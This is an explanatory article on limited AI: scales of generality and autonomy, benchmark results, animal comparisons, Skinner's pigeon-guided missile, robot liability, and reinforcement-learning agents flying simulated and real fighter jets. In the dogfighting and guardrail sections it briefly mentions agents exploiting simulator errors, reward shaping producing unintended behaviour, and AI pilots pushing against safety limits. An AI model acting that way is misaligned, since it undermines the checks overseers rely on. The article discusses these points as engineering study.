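# AI below human level: risks, benefits and military uses

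## What does it mean for an AI system to be below human level?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is below human level if skilled people still do much of human mental work better than it does. Every AI system in use in December 2026 is below human level, including the chess programs that beat the best human players. Software without general intelligence is still used for serious work. It can fly a fighter aircraft, guide a drone to a vehicle or identify a promising drug, so people have to decide how far to trust it long before any machine matches a person at everything.

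Limited AI means any AI system below human level, and there are two kinds. Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks, such as steering a drone or predicting the shape of a protein. General-purpose AI does many different tasks, including some that its makers never trained it for, but does not match people on every task. Human-level AI would do roughly all human cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled person.

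### Performance and generality

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as "human level". *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that is better known as "Levels of AGI", reviews nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine about as capable as a person. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. An older definition requires a machine to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but does not specify which tasks or which people. Two other researchers argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time already qualified because they could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are not reliably correct.

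Their own proposal was a grid that rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
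| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

The chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold are in the bottom row, for systems that outperform every human, but both are still limited AI because each does only one job. ChatGPT is at the top of the general column. In 2023 it could already write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but a general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and ChatGPT was still Emerging on most of them.

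That placing is three years old and current models are far stronger, but the gaps in the grid remain. Morris and colleagues offered no set of tests to go with it, called their placings approximate, and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They also warned that a system's ability in theory can differ from its ability in use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

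The two columns drew an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how narrow or how general it is. They set out five levels, above a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game, with no carry-over even to closely related ones.
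- G.2: a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all of them.

AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is rated G.1, and ChatGPT-3.5 is rated G.3. A Waymo self-driving car is rated G.2, and it is the best argument for the extra levels. Driving takes route planning, obstacle avoidance and a grasp of traffic rules, so it is much broader than playing one board game but much narrower than what a chatbot can do. A grid with two columns would probably put the car in the same column as Stockfish. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that researchers still need consistent ways to measure these levels, so the scale is better for describing systems than for certifying them.

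### Autonomy and the position of the person

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person, and it varies separately from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the point with one example agent, a program that takes actions towards a goal on a user's behalf. The model, the tools and the user's request stay the same throughout. Only the user's role changes, and with it the level of autonomy, which is therefore a decision for the designer. (The word "agent" itself is slippery. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers apply it to anything from a program that calls a tool to one that pursues a long objective by itself.)

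Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy as a choice, though they tie it more closely to ability. Their scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better systems "unlock" the higher levels, but designers may still prefer a lower one. They expected full autonomy to need at least an Exceptional general system. However, they use "unlock" to mean that an arrangement is likely to work well and find users. Someone can still deploy a crude system unsupervised, just as land mines act without a person despite having no intelligence.

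Military writing usually describes autonomy by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Take a small attack drone with a camera and software that recognises vehicles.

With a person in the loop, the software marks a truck on the operator's screen and the drone keeps circling until the operator approves the strike. With a person on the loop, the drone picks the truck and begins its dive without waiting for approval, while the operator watches the video and can call it off. With the person out of the loop, the operator launches the drone towards an area, and it attacks whatever its software classifies as a target without further involvement from the operator.

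The drone recognizes targets equally well in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether a person has the chance to catch a mistake. That chance can be smaller than it looks. An operator on the loop needs a working radio link and enough time to react, so jamming that cuts the link in mid-dive leaves the operator out of the loop, whatever the plan was. Mixed cases are also common. In terminal guidance, a person typically chooses the truck and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so the person is in the loop for the choice and out of it for the final seconds. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a drone whose operator could have stopped it but didn't still meets the definition.

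### Why a single line misleads

Whether the best models of late 2026 count as above human level depends almost entirely on the test.

AI systems look superhuman in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread, had been open since 1859 when AI helped to prove it in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of that result written for the proof checker Lean as a sign of recent progress, along with AI-assisted and formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This was a different kind of feat, because people had already proved the theorem and the models rewrote the proof so that a computer can check every step.

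AI agents fail more often than they succeed at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures whether an AI agent can complete a real commission from start to end. The test has 240 self-contained projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, and represents over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The Decoder reported that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and that the headline score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

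The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that within eight months Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about double the 8.3% of the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The 15.8% score leaves out partial work that a client could finish by hand, because a nearly acceptable animation scores the same as a blank file. It also compares the AI with a different specialist for each project. Very few architects could deliver the animation jobs, so a single human freelancer would presumably do badly on the full set. The score therefore can't be read as "a sixth of a human", but it is good evidence about whether a client can hand over a whole commission and do no further work on it. Mostly, the client still can't. Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2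 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, tests models on questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, as the share of families in which a model got all 16 answers right over four tries at each of the four questions. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, fell from 93.4% on a single try to 73.7%.

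The drop is so steep because one mistake sharply lowers a question's score, and a family's score is the product of its four questions' scores. The researchers ran every question six times. A question's score is the chance that four of those runs, drawn at random, are all correct. If a model was right *c* times out of six, that chance is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. One mistake in six runs gives 5/15, or a third, so a single mistake on one question lowers an otherwise perfect family's score to 33%.

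Still, the fall is smaller than chance would produce. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would mean answering about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 tries (0.978^16), well below its actual 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Asking it those questions again will not help much. Asking another company's model may not help either, because different companies' models often fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

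The exam includes only questions that at least one trial model had failed, so its scores are a poor measure of how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The exam's makers also didn't test whether people are consistent. People working alone and without tools scored 90.8% on a single try at the original questions, which is lower than the leading models' single-try scores. So the exam gives no grounds for saying that people are more reliable overall.

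Its most useful finding is that people and models tend to make mistakes in different categories. On the full pool of 315 candidate questions, people did worst in the mathematical and algorithmic category (76%) and best in vision (84%). On the final set, models did best in mathematics (98%) and worst in vision (83%). The two sets differ, so only the order of the categories can be compared, but that order is nearly reversed. Counting objects and reading text in pictures are among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Extra reasoning time does little to help models with visual questions. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical questions and by 3 on visual ones.

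A single AI system can be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, a profile the research literature often calls "jagged". An average across those tasks doesn't show how well the system does any particular one. Adding animals as the lower levels of a single scale doesn't solve this problem, since no animal proves theorems and many see well.

### Abilities and connections

The risk a system poses depends on which abilities it has and what it is connected to. In 2023, Morris and colleagues suggested that strong chemical engineering skills and weak ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination in a model. A single overall grade would hide that combination. AI developers' safety policies likewise tie safeguards to particular dangerous abilities.

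Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of the second part, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or reachable only through people. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 despite its skill, because it can affect only the game board. The Waymo car scores 4 because it drives on real streets, where nobody can undo its mistakes. The same model can also score higher without becoming more intelligent. A financial adviser program that recommends trades needs a person to act on its advice, but with access to the market it can execute trades worth millions by itself.

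Who uses the system also matters. Morris and colleagues expected the risks from narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, to come mostly from human actions, including accidental misuse. Anthropic's latest release is designed around that concern. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and would score the same on any scale of intelligence. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations must apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in those fields.

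## Is animal-level AI a real stage?

AI was doing advanced mathematics before anyone had built a robot as capable around the house as a cat, so it has not developed by matching one animal after another and then humans. People who build robots often compare them with animals, calling one machine as clever as an insect and another as clever as a mouse. Animals are a useful measure of single abilities, and a wartime experiment with pigeons shows how little intelligence it takes to guide a bomb.

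### Moravec's ladder

The best-known version of the ladder comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected robots comparable to reptiles next, once computers were a thousand times faster.

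Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put numbers on the idea. He used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, as an exchange rate between brains and computers. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

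1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. The support is weak, because nobody had measured that fraction and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

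A year later Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, filled in the middle of the ladder.

| Level | MIPS | What a machine at this level does, according to Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| Smart bomb | 10 | Follows a patch of grey in an image |
| Housefly | 100 | Follows a road |
| Guppy | 1,000 | Finds its way around an unfamiliar building |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Does almost any simple chore (expected by 2010) |
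| Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million | Matches human intellect (expected by 2040) |

Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and by the crudest measure they have. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second, which is roughly 100 million MIPS. (An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but the estimate is too rough for that to matter.)

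By Moravec's figures, the card matches a human brain in speed but has less memory than a mouse brain. He allowed one byte for each of the human brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in all. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about a 3,000th of that. He also estimated that brains and computers both need about one megabyte per MIPS, so a mouse brain would need 100,000 megabytes, about three times what the card holds.

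The comparison shows that Moravec was good at forecasting hardware, but not that a computer with enough processing power will behave like an animal at that level, since the card does nothing without software and training. The economist Robin Hanson questioned him about the link between hardware and behavior in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the computing power each researcher has, Hanson asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest?

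Moravec said that if the idea was wrong, people would eventually find animal or human skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. He saw no sign of such a skill in 1999.

He also compared human abilities to a landscape and computing to a rising flood, an image that has held up better than the ladder. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social life are on the peaks. The flood covers the low ground first, so machines would prove theorems long before they could tidy a kitchen.

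### What a cat has

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025, thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack abilities that a cat has. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can do what a house cat does, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 saying that merely making LLMs bigger will never produce human-level AI.

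LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build what he thinks is missing. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that it aims to create systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan. The central part is a "world model", which LeCun defined in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) as a system that predicts the world's next state from its current state and an imagined action. A cat presumably makes a similar prediction before it jumps onto a shelf.

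LeCun thinks generating video is the wrong way to learn such a model, because most detail in the physical world is unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes his alternative, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores the rest. Models from his company, AMI, can already flag physically impossible events in a video. This is still some way short of a cat's intelligence, and LeCun has a commercial interest in promoting the approach.

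His claim about planning is the weakest part of his argument. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that LLMs have no ability "to really search for an answer", and that having them reason step by step is a very inefficient workaround. Even if it is inefficient, it is hard to see how Anthropic's models could have formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without some form of search. His case is much stronger for physical tasks.

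One reply to LeCun is that artificial networks already match parts of animal brains. Edge-detecting programs do much of the retina's work, which was the starting point of Moravec's argument. For navigation, several groups have trained small networks from scratch to keep track of their position, and found that the networks formed internal maps of space. Some of the units behave like grid cells, the neurons that help a rat track where it is.

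However, a network with a rat-like component may still be unable to do what the rat does. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose models on navigation. In one test, adapted from a classic experiment with rats, the model was shown a roundabout walk through a building and then had to find a shortcut. The leading models of 2024 performed near chance on several of these tests, even with an overhead map.

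### Machines at animals' tasks

The Animal-AI Environment is the most developed attempt to test machines the way psychologists test animals. In a simulated 3D arena, the player, a small ball or cartoon animal, collects green and yellow spheres that stand for food and avoids red ones that stand for punishment. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes its 900 tasks, arranged in ten levels. In the first level, the player fetches food in an open space. In later levels, it has to remember food that has rolled behind a wall, or push the correct block to free food from a trap.

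More than 60 teams entered programs in a 2019 competition without seeing the tasks in advance. The two best entries outscored children aged 6 to 10 at fetching food and did about as well at choosing between rewards, but the children did better overall. Voudouris and colleagues later trained two standard learning programs on a third of the tasks and tested them on all 900. One would have placed 25th of 64, just ahead of a program with simple handwritten rules, and the other 61st, one place below a program that moved at random.

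Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, had three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, control the player in 40 of the tasks. The models passed some of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, and never beat the ten best competition entries. The 59 children who had played the same 40 tasks did better at every level.

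The set-up put the models at a disadvantage compared with the children, who could correct course continuously. The models wrote short scripts of moves and got one picture after each script, so a model that turned all the way round could miss food that it passed mid-turn. All three models are more than two years old, so the results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Despite the name, no animals took part, and the models were compared with children.

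*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) compares newer models with rodents. It rebuilds nine laboratory tests for rats and mice as maps drawn in text characters. The models got no explanation of any task and had to work out the goal from rewards, as a rat does. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, against about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

The scores behind the average vary widely between tasks. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from four of eight arms without re-entering an arm it has already emptied. Opus 4.7 always succeeded, while rodents succeed about 70% of the time. In the shuttle box, an animal learns to change compartments at a signal to avoid a shock. Rats manage this about 70% of the time, but none of the seven leading commercial models got above 60%, and most scored between 10% and 40%. A very simple learning program scored 100% on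 the shuttle box and zero in every maze.

Bugaud did not test rodents on these tasks. He estimated their scores from published learning curves and says they are only order-of-magnitude reference points. For each task, he also counted only the best of three ways of drawing the map, which favors the models. The text map also marks the underwater platform, which a real mouse has to find by swimming. So a language model can match a rodent at the part of the task that remains when the seeing and swimming have been done for it.

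A fairer contest would require the AI to control a body. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers that included LeCun, proposed one called the "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The embodied version tests whether an artificial animal can handle the physical world as well as a living one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees.

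Zador and colleagues argued that most of the work of reaching human-level AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the last step to human intelligence would be much smaller. This treats intelligence as a ladder with animal abilities on the lower rungs. Language models are evidence against that view, since they reached advanced mathematics without first matching the abilities of a beaver. But the proposal is right that AI still lags behind animals in perception and movement. As recently as September 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues released a benchmark and training scenes, in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, to teach video models that an object still exists when something hides it, which many animals know without being taught.

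### Project Pigeon

A weapon doesn't need most of the abilities of a cat or a beaver. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a bomb, a project he later called "a crackpot idea". His account, *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), explains how it worked.

In Skinner's first design, from 1940, a pigeon in a harness steered with its head. Raising or lowering its head worked the motors of a hoist as the apparatus rolled towards a bull's-eye with grain at the centre. The design did not suit a real missile because the birds reacted slowly to small shifts in a distant target.

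In the later design, the pigeon steered the missile by pecking. A lens in the missile's nose projected an image of the ground onto a translucent plate, and the pigeon pecked at the target in the image because it had learned that this produced grain. Each peck jolted open four air valves around the plate. If the target was in the centre, air came in equally on every side and the missile held its course. If the image drifted by even a quarter of an inch, the pecks let in more air on one side, and the difference in pressure moved the controls to correct the course.

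Skinner's team gave the birds grain only occasionally, so they learned to keep pecking for minutes without any. The team also taught them to ignore patches that stood for clouds and anti-aircraft fire. One bird tracked a street corner on an aerial map for five minutes, although it would have lost the target if it had paused for a second or two.

To guard against lapses, the engineers put three pigeons in the missile's nose, each with its own lens and plate, and the missile followed the majority. If two ships were close together, the birds might choose different ones. At least two would always choose the same ship, and the apparatus could then punish a bird that chose the other. Skinner reports that a punished bird switched to the majority's ship immediately.

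The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for Skinner's work on using pigeons to guide missiles from June 1943 and refused to extend the contract in January 1944. The pigeons were meant for the Pelican, a gliding missile that no homing device had yet managed to steer, and Skinner's team had only a rough idea of the signal the missile needed. At a final hearing, one scientist calculated that the pigeons' signal would make the missile swing wildly and lose its target, although another had watched the birds keep a simulator under excellent control.

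Skinner opened a box to show the committee a live pigeon at work. The bird pecked perfectly, and the committee tried not to laugh. The official reason for rejecting the project was that it would delay others with more immediate promise in combat.

Skinner was defending his own invention, so his account of the rejection may be one-sided. But the US Navy later revived the idea as ORCON (for "organic control"), and its tests broadly supported him. A single pigeon occasionally lost the target but generally tracked well. Skinner thought that three or seven birds together would be about as reliable as the other parts of a guided missile at the time. All these tests used simulators, so we don't know how the birds would have performed in a falling bomb.

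The pigeon did not know what a ship or a war was. It could recognize a pattern and respond to it steadily, and people did everything else, including choosing the target. Software in a modern attack drone often has the same narrow job in the last seconds of flight. Moravec estimated that the smart bombs of the 1990s had 10 MIPS of computing power, a tenth of a housefly's. The pigeons worked from what they could see, so an enemy could not jam them as it could the radio-controlled missiles of their day. That advantage still matters for drones.

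### Should the law treat robots like animals?

Animals act on their own and sometimes hurt people, and the law has dealt with this for centuries without deciding what animals understand. In 2009, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed that the law could treat robots the same way. Kate Darling made a broader case for the comparison in her book *The New Breed* (2021).

Under traditional English and American common law, someone who keeps a tiger pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. A dog's owner is automatically liable only if they had reason to know the dog was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before, though many American states now make owners pay for the first bite too. A court could treat an experimental heavy robot like the tiger and a household robot like the dog. The victim could then sue the owner without anyone having to establish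 whether the robot intended the harm.

The comparison's main weakness is that it leaves out the manufacturer. A breeder has limited influence over how a dog turns out and none after the sale, whereas a robot's maker designs its behaviour and can change it overnight with a software update. Making the owner pay for a faulty update would be unfair and would give the maker less reason to prevent the next one. Product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for defects, fits such cases better. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software.

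Owners also know roughly what to expect from a dog. They have much less to go on with a machine whose profile is uneven.

The rule about earlier bites has another problem. As Moravec pointed out, animals learn individually, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into thousands of others. A bite warns an owner about one dog, whereas an injury caused by one robot is a warning about every robot running the same software, and most of their owners may never hear of it.

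## How does an AI without general intelligence fly a fighter aircraft?

An AI without general intelligence can fly a fighter because controlling the aircraft from moment to moment is a narrow task. Many times a second, the software reads data about the aircraft and its surroundings and adjusts the controls. It doesn't need to understand what a war is. It learns by practicing in a simulator, over far more flights than a human pilot could make in a lifetime.

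The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score (the "reward"). The clearest published example for a fighter is an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a 2020 competition in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes how it worked.

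### Learning to dogfight

The agent's input, called the state, included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, the acceleration and fuel of its own F-16, and the opponent's remaining "health". These figures were all exact, which they never are in a real fight.

The agent controlled the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle. It set all four 50 times per simulated second.

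The simulated gun did damage whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of the nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

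Damage alone is a poor teacher. A beginner that moves the controls at random may never get an opponent into so narrow a cone, so it never earns a reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards and penalties for the steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. One penalty depended on the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent:

penalty = (angle / 180)^*λ*.

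For two of the agent's attack routines, *λ* was 4/9. The penalty for an aiming error of 9 degrees was therefore 0.26, compared with 0.05 if *λ* had been 1, so the agent still had a good reason to correct small errors. Another penalty, which kept the agent away from the ground, was close to zero at 1,600 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,000 feet.

During training, one neural network chose the actions and another predicted how much reward would follow from them. The software repeatedly adjusted the second network to match the rewards that the agent actually received, and adjusted the first to prefer actions with high predictions. Overall, training aimed for the largest possible sum over time of

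*r* + *αH*,

where *r* is the reward at each step, *H* (entropy) measures how varied the agent's choices are, and *α* sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, an agent can settle on the first trick that works and never find a better one.

The finished agent had three separately trained routines. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, one took risky shots at close range, and one shot more cautiously. A fourth network chose between them ten times a second. Each routine took up to a month to train. The agent trained first against easy scripted opponents, then against harder ones, including earlier versions of itself, once it was winning more than half its fights.

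DeMay, White and colleagues warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that reward shaping often encourages behavior the designers didn't intend, and that it can keep an agent from finding the best strategy because the designers have already specified part of the answer. They ran the competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and built practice opponents for it. They trained their own best agent mainly by having it fight earlier versions of itself while the task gradually got harder.

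The Lockheed agent was also sensitive to tiny numerical differences. When the engineers ran the same network on a different kind of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about a millionth. Over thousands of steps, that was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. They solved the problem by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, held the final of the eight-team AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. An agent from Heron Systems, which was not one of the usual defense contractors, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew the simulator in a virtual reality headset.

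Heron's agent won 5–0. According to DeMay and colleagues, it won with quick, very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met. Banger got past those early passes only in the fifth fight, by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

Five fights are a small sample. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each one would still lose all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5). Luck is a less likely explanation because two different agents each won every fight, but the conditions favored the software. The agents received the opponent's exact position at every instant, and Defense News reported that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The trials are good evidence that software can outshoot an expert in a simulator, but they don't show how it would do in a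 real aircraft.

### From the simulator to the air

No simulator matches a real aircraft perfectly, and an agent can learn to rely on the simulator's errors. A common remedy is to randomize the simulation. In one practice flight the aircraft has a little more drag than the designers expect, and in the next it has weaker engines. An agent that can fly all these versions has a better chance with the real aircraft, which probably falls within the range they cover. Pope and colleagues named randomization as one of the next steps towards putting their agent in a full-scale aircraft.

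The best public measurements of how well this works come from drone racing, in which pilots wearing video goggles steer small quadcopters through a course of gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduced Swift, an agent trained in simulation using data from real flights. Swift raced three human champions and won several races against each.

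Swift flew in a controlled indoor setting, and its developers trained it with the help of a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone with outside cameras. The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such systems. Each drone had to find its way with one camera and its own motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, which the team built at Delft University of Technology. Its control network has just three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. In training, the team varied most of the simulated drone's properties by 40% or more.

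MonoRace knocked out three human world champions in a row, finishing in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The fastest time listed for any human in the tournament is 19.14 seconds. (The results give no finishing time for either side in the final, although MonoRace won it.)

The Delft team's simulator predicted lap times well but did not predict crashes well. In simulation, every version of the agent finished about 90% of its runs. In real flights, the version that won the separate time trial for AI teams finished five out of seven. It crashed twice because hard turns pushed its motion sensor past its limit. The simulator also left out errors the drone made in estimating its position from camera images, and some of those caused crashes too. A good record in simulation is therefore much better evidence of how fast an agent can fly than of how often it will crash.

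MonoRace also could not adapt beyond the task it had trained for. In a race between four AI drones, it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft. Its vision system relies on rectangular gates, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a new shape without practice. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, lists races that mix people and robots among the field's unsolved problems.

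### Keeping the aircraft inside safe limits

Training can make a neural network unlikely to fly the aircraft into the ground, but it cannot guarantee that this will never happen, so engineers can add a simpler program between the network and the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one such program, called Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force has converted so that computers can fly it.

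Guardrails constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a fixed escape maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. It finds the point on that predicted path where the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit, and calls the remaining margin *h*. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

*λ* is a mixing weight, unrelated to the exponent in Lockheed's reward, and *β* sets how early the program intervenes. When the margin *h* is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot (a person or an AI agent) has control. At the limit, where *h* is 0, *λ* is 1 and the escape maneuver has full control. The two commands have equal weight when *βh* is about 0.7.

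In September 2024, a human pilot tried to fly past a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of the permitted airspace. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside those boundaries in all 14 tests. The force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*, and the jet bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

These were strong results, but the mathematical guarantee behind them applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind. The program also supervised a human pilot in the tests, and an AI agent might push against the limits in ways that a test pilot wouldn't think of. Such a program can keep a jet out of forbidden airspace, but it does nothing to ensure that the jet attacks the right target.

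### Flight tests since 2022

AI agents first flew the X-62A jet through combat maneuvers in 12 flights at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in December 2022. Some agents fought simulated opponents at close range, and others fought them from farther away than a pilot can see. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the main purpose was to learn how real flight differed from the simulator. Engineers could switch from one agent to another in minutes.

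In September 2023, the X-62A dogfought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the AI agents flew defensively at first and then attacked in nose-to-nose passes. Starting in December 2022, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

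The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 1,760 feet per second, so 2,000 feet takes

2,000 / 1,760 = 1.1 seconds.

An agent that acts 50 times a second, as Lockheed's did in 2020, would adjust the controls about 57 times in just over a second, while a safety pilot would have time for perhaps one decision.

It is unclear whether 1,200 mph was the speed of each jet or the speed at which they approached each other. Kohler doesn't specify, while Defense News gives it as the jets' own speed. At that speed, two jets flying head-on would cover a 2,000-foot gap in less than 0.6 seconds. The figure seems more likely to be the approach speed, because each jet would then be flying at about 600 mph, a normal speed for a dogfight, whereas 1,200 mph is more than one and a half times the speed of sound.

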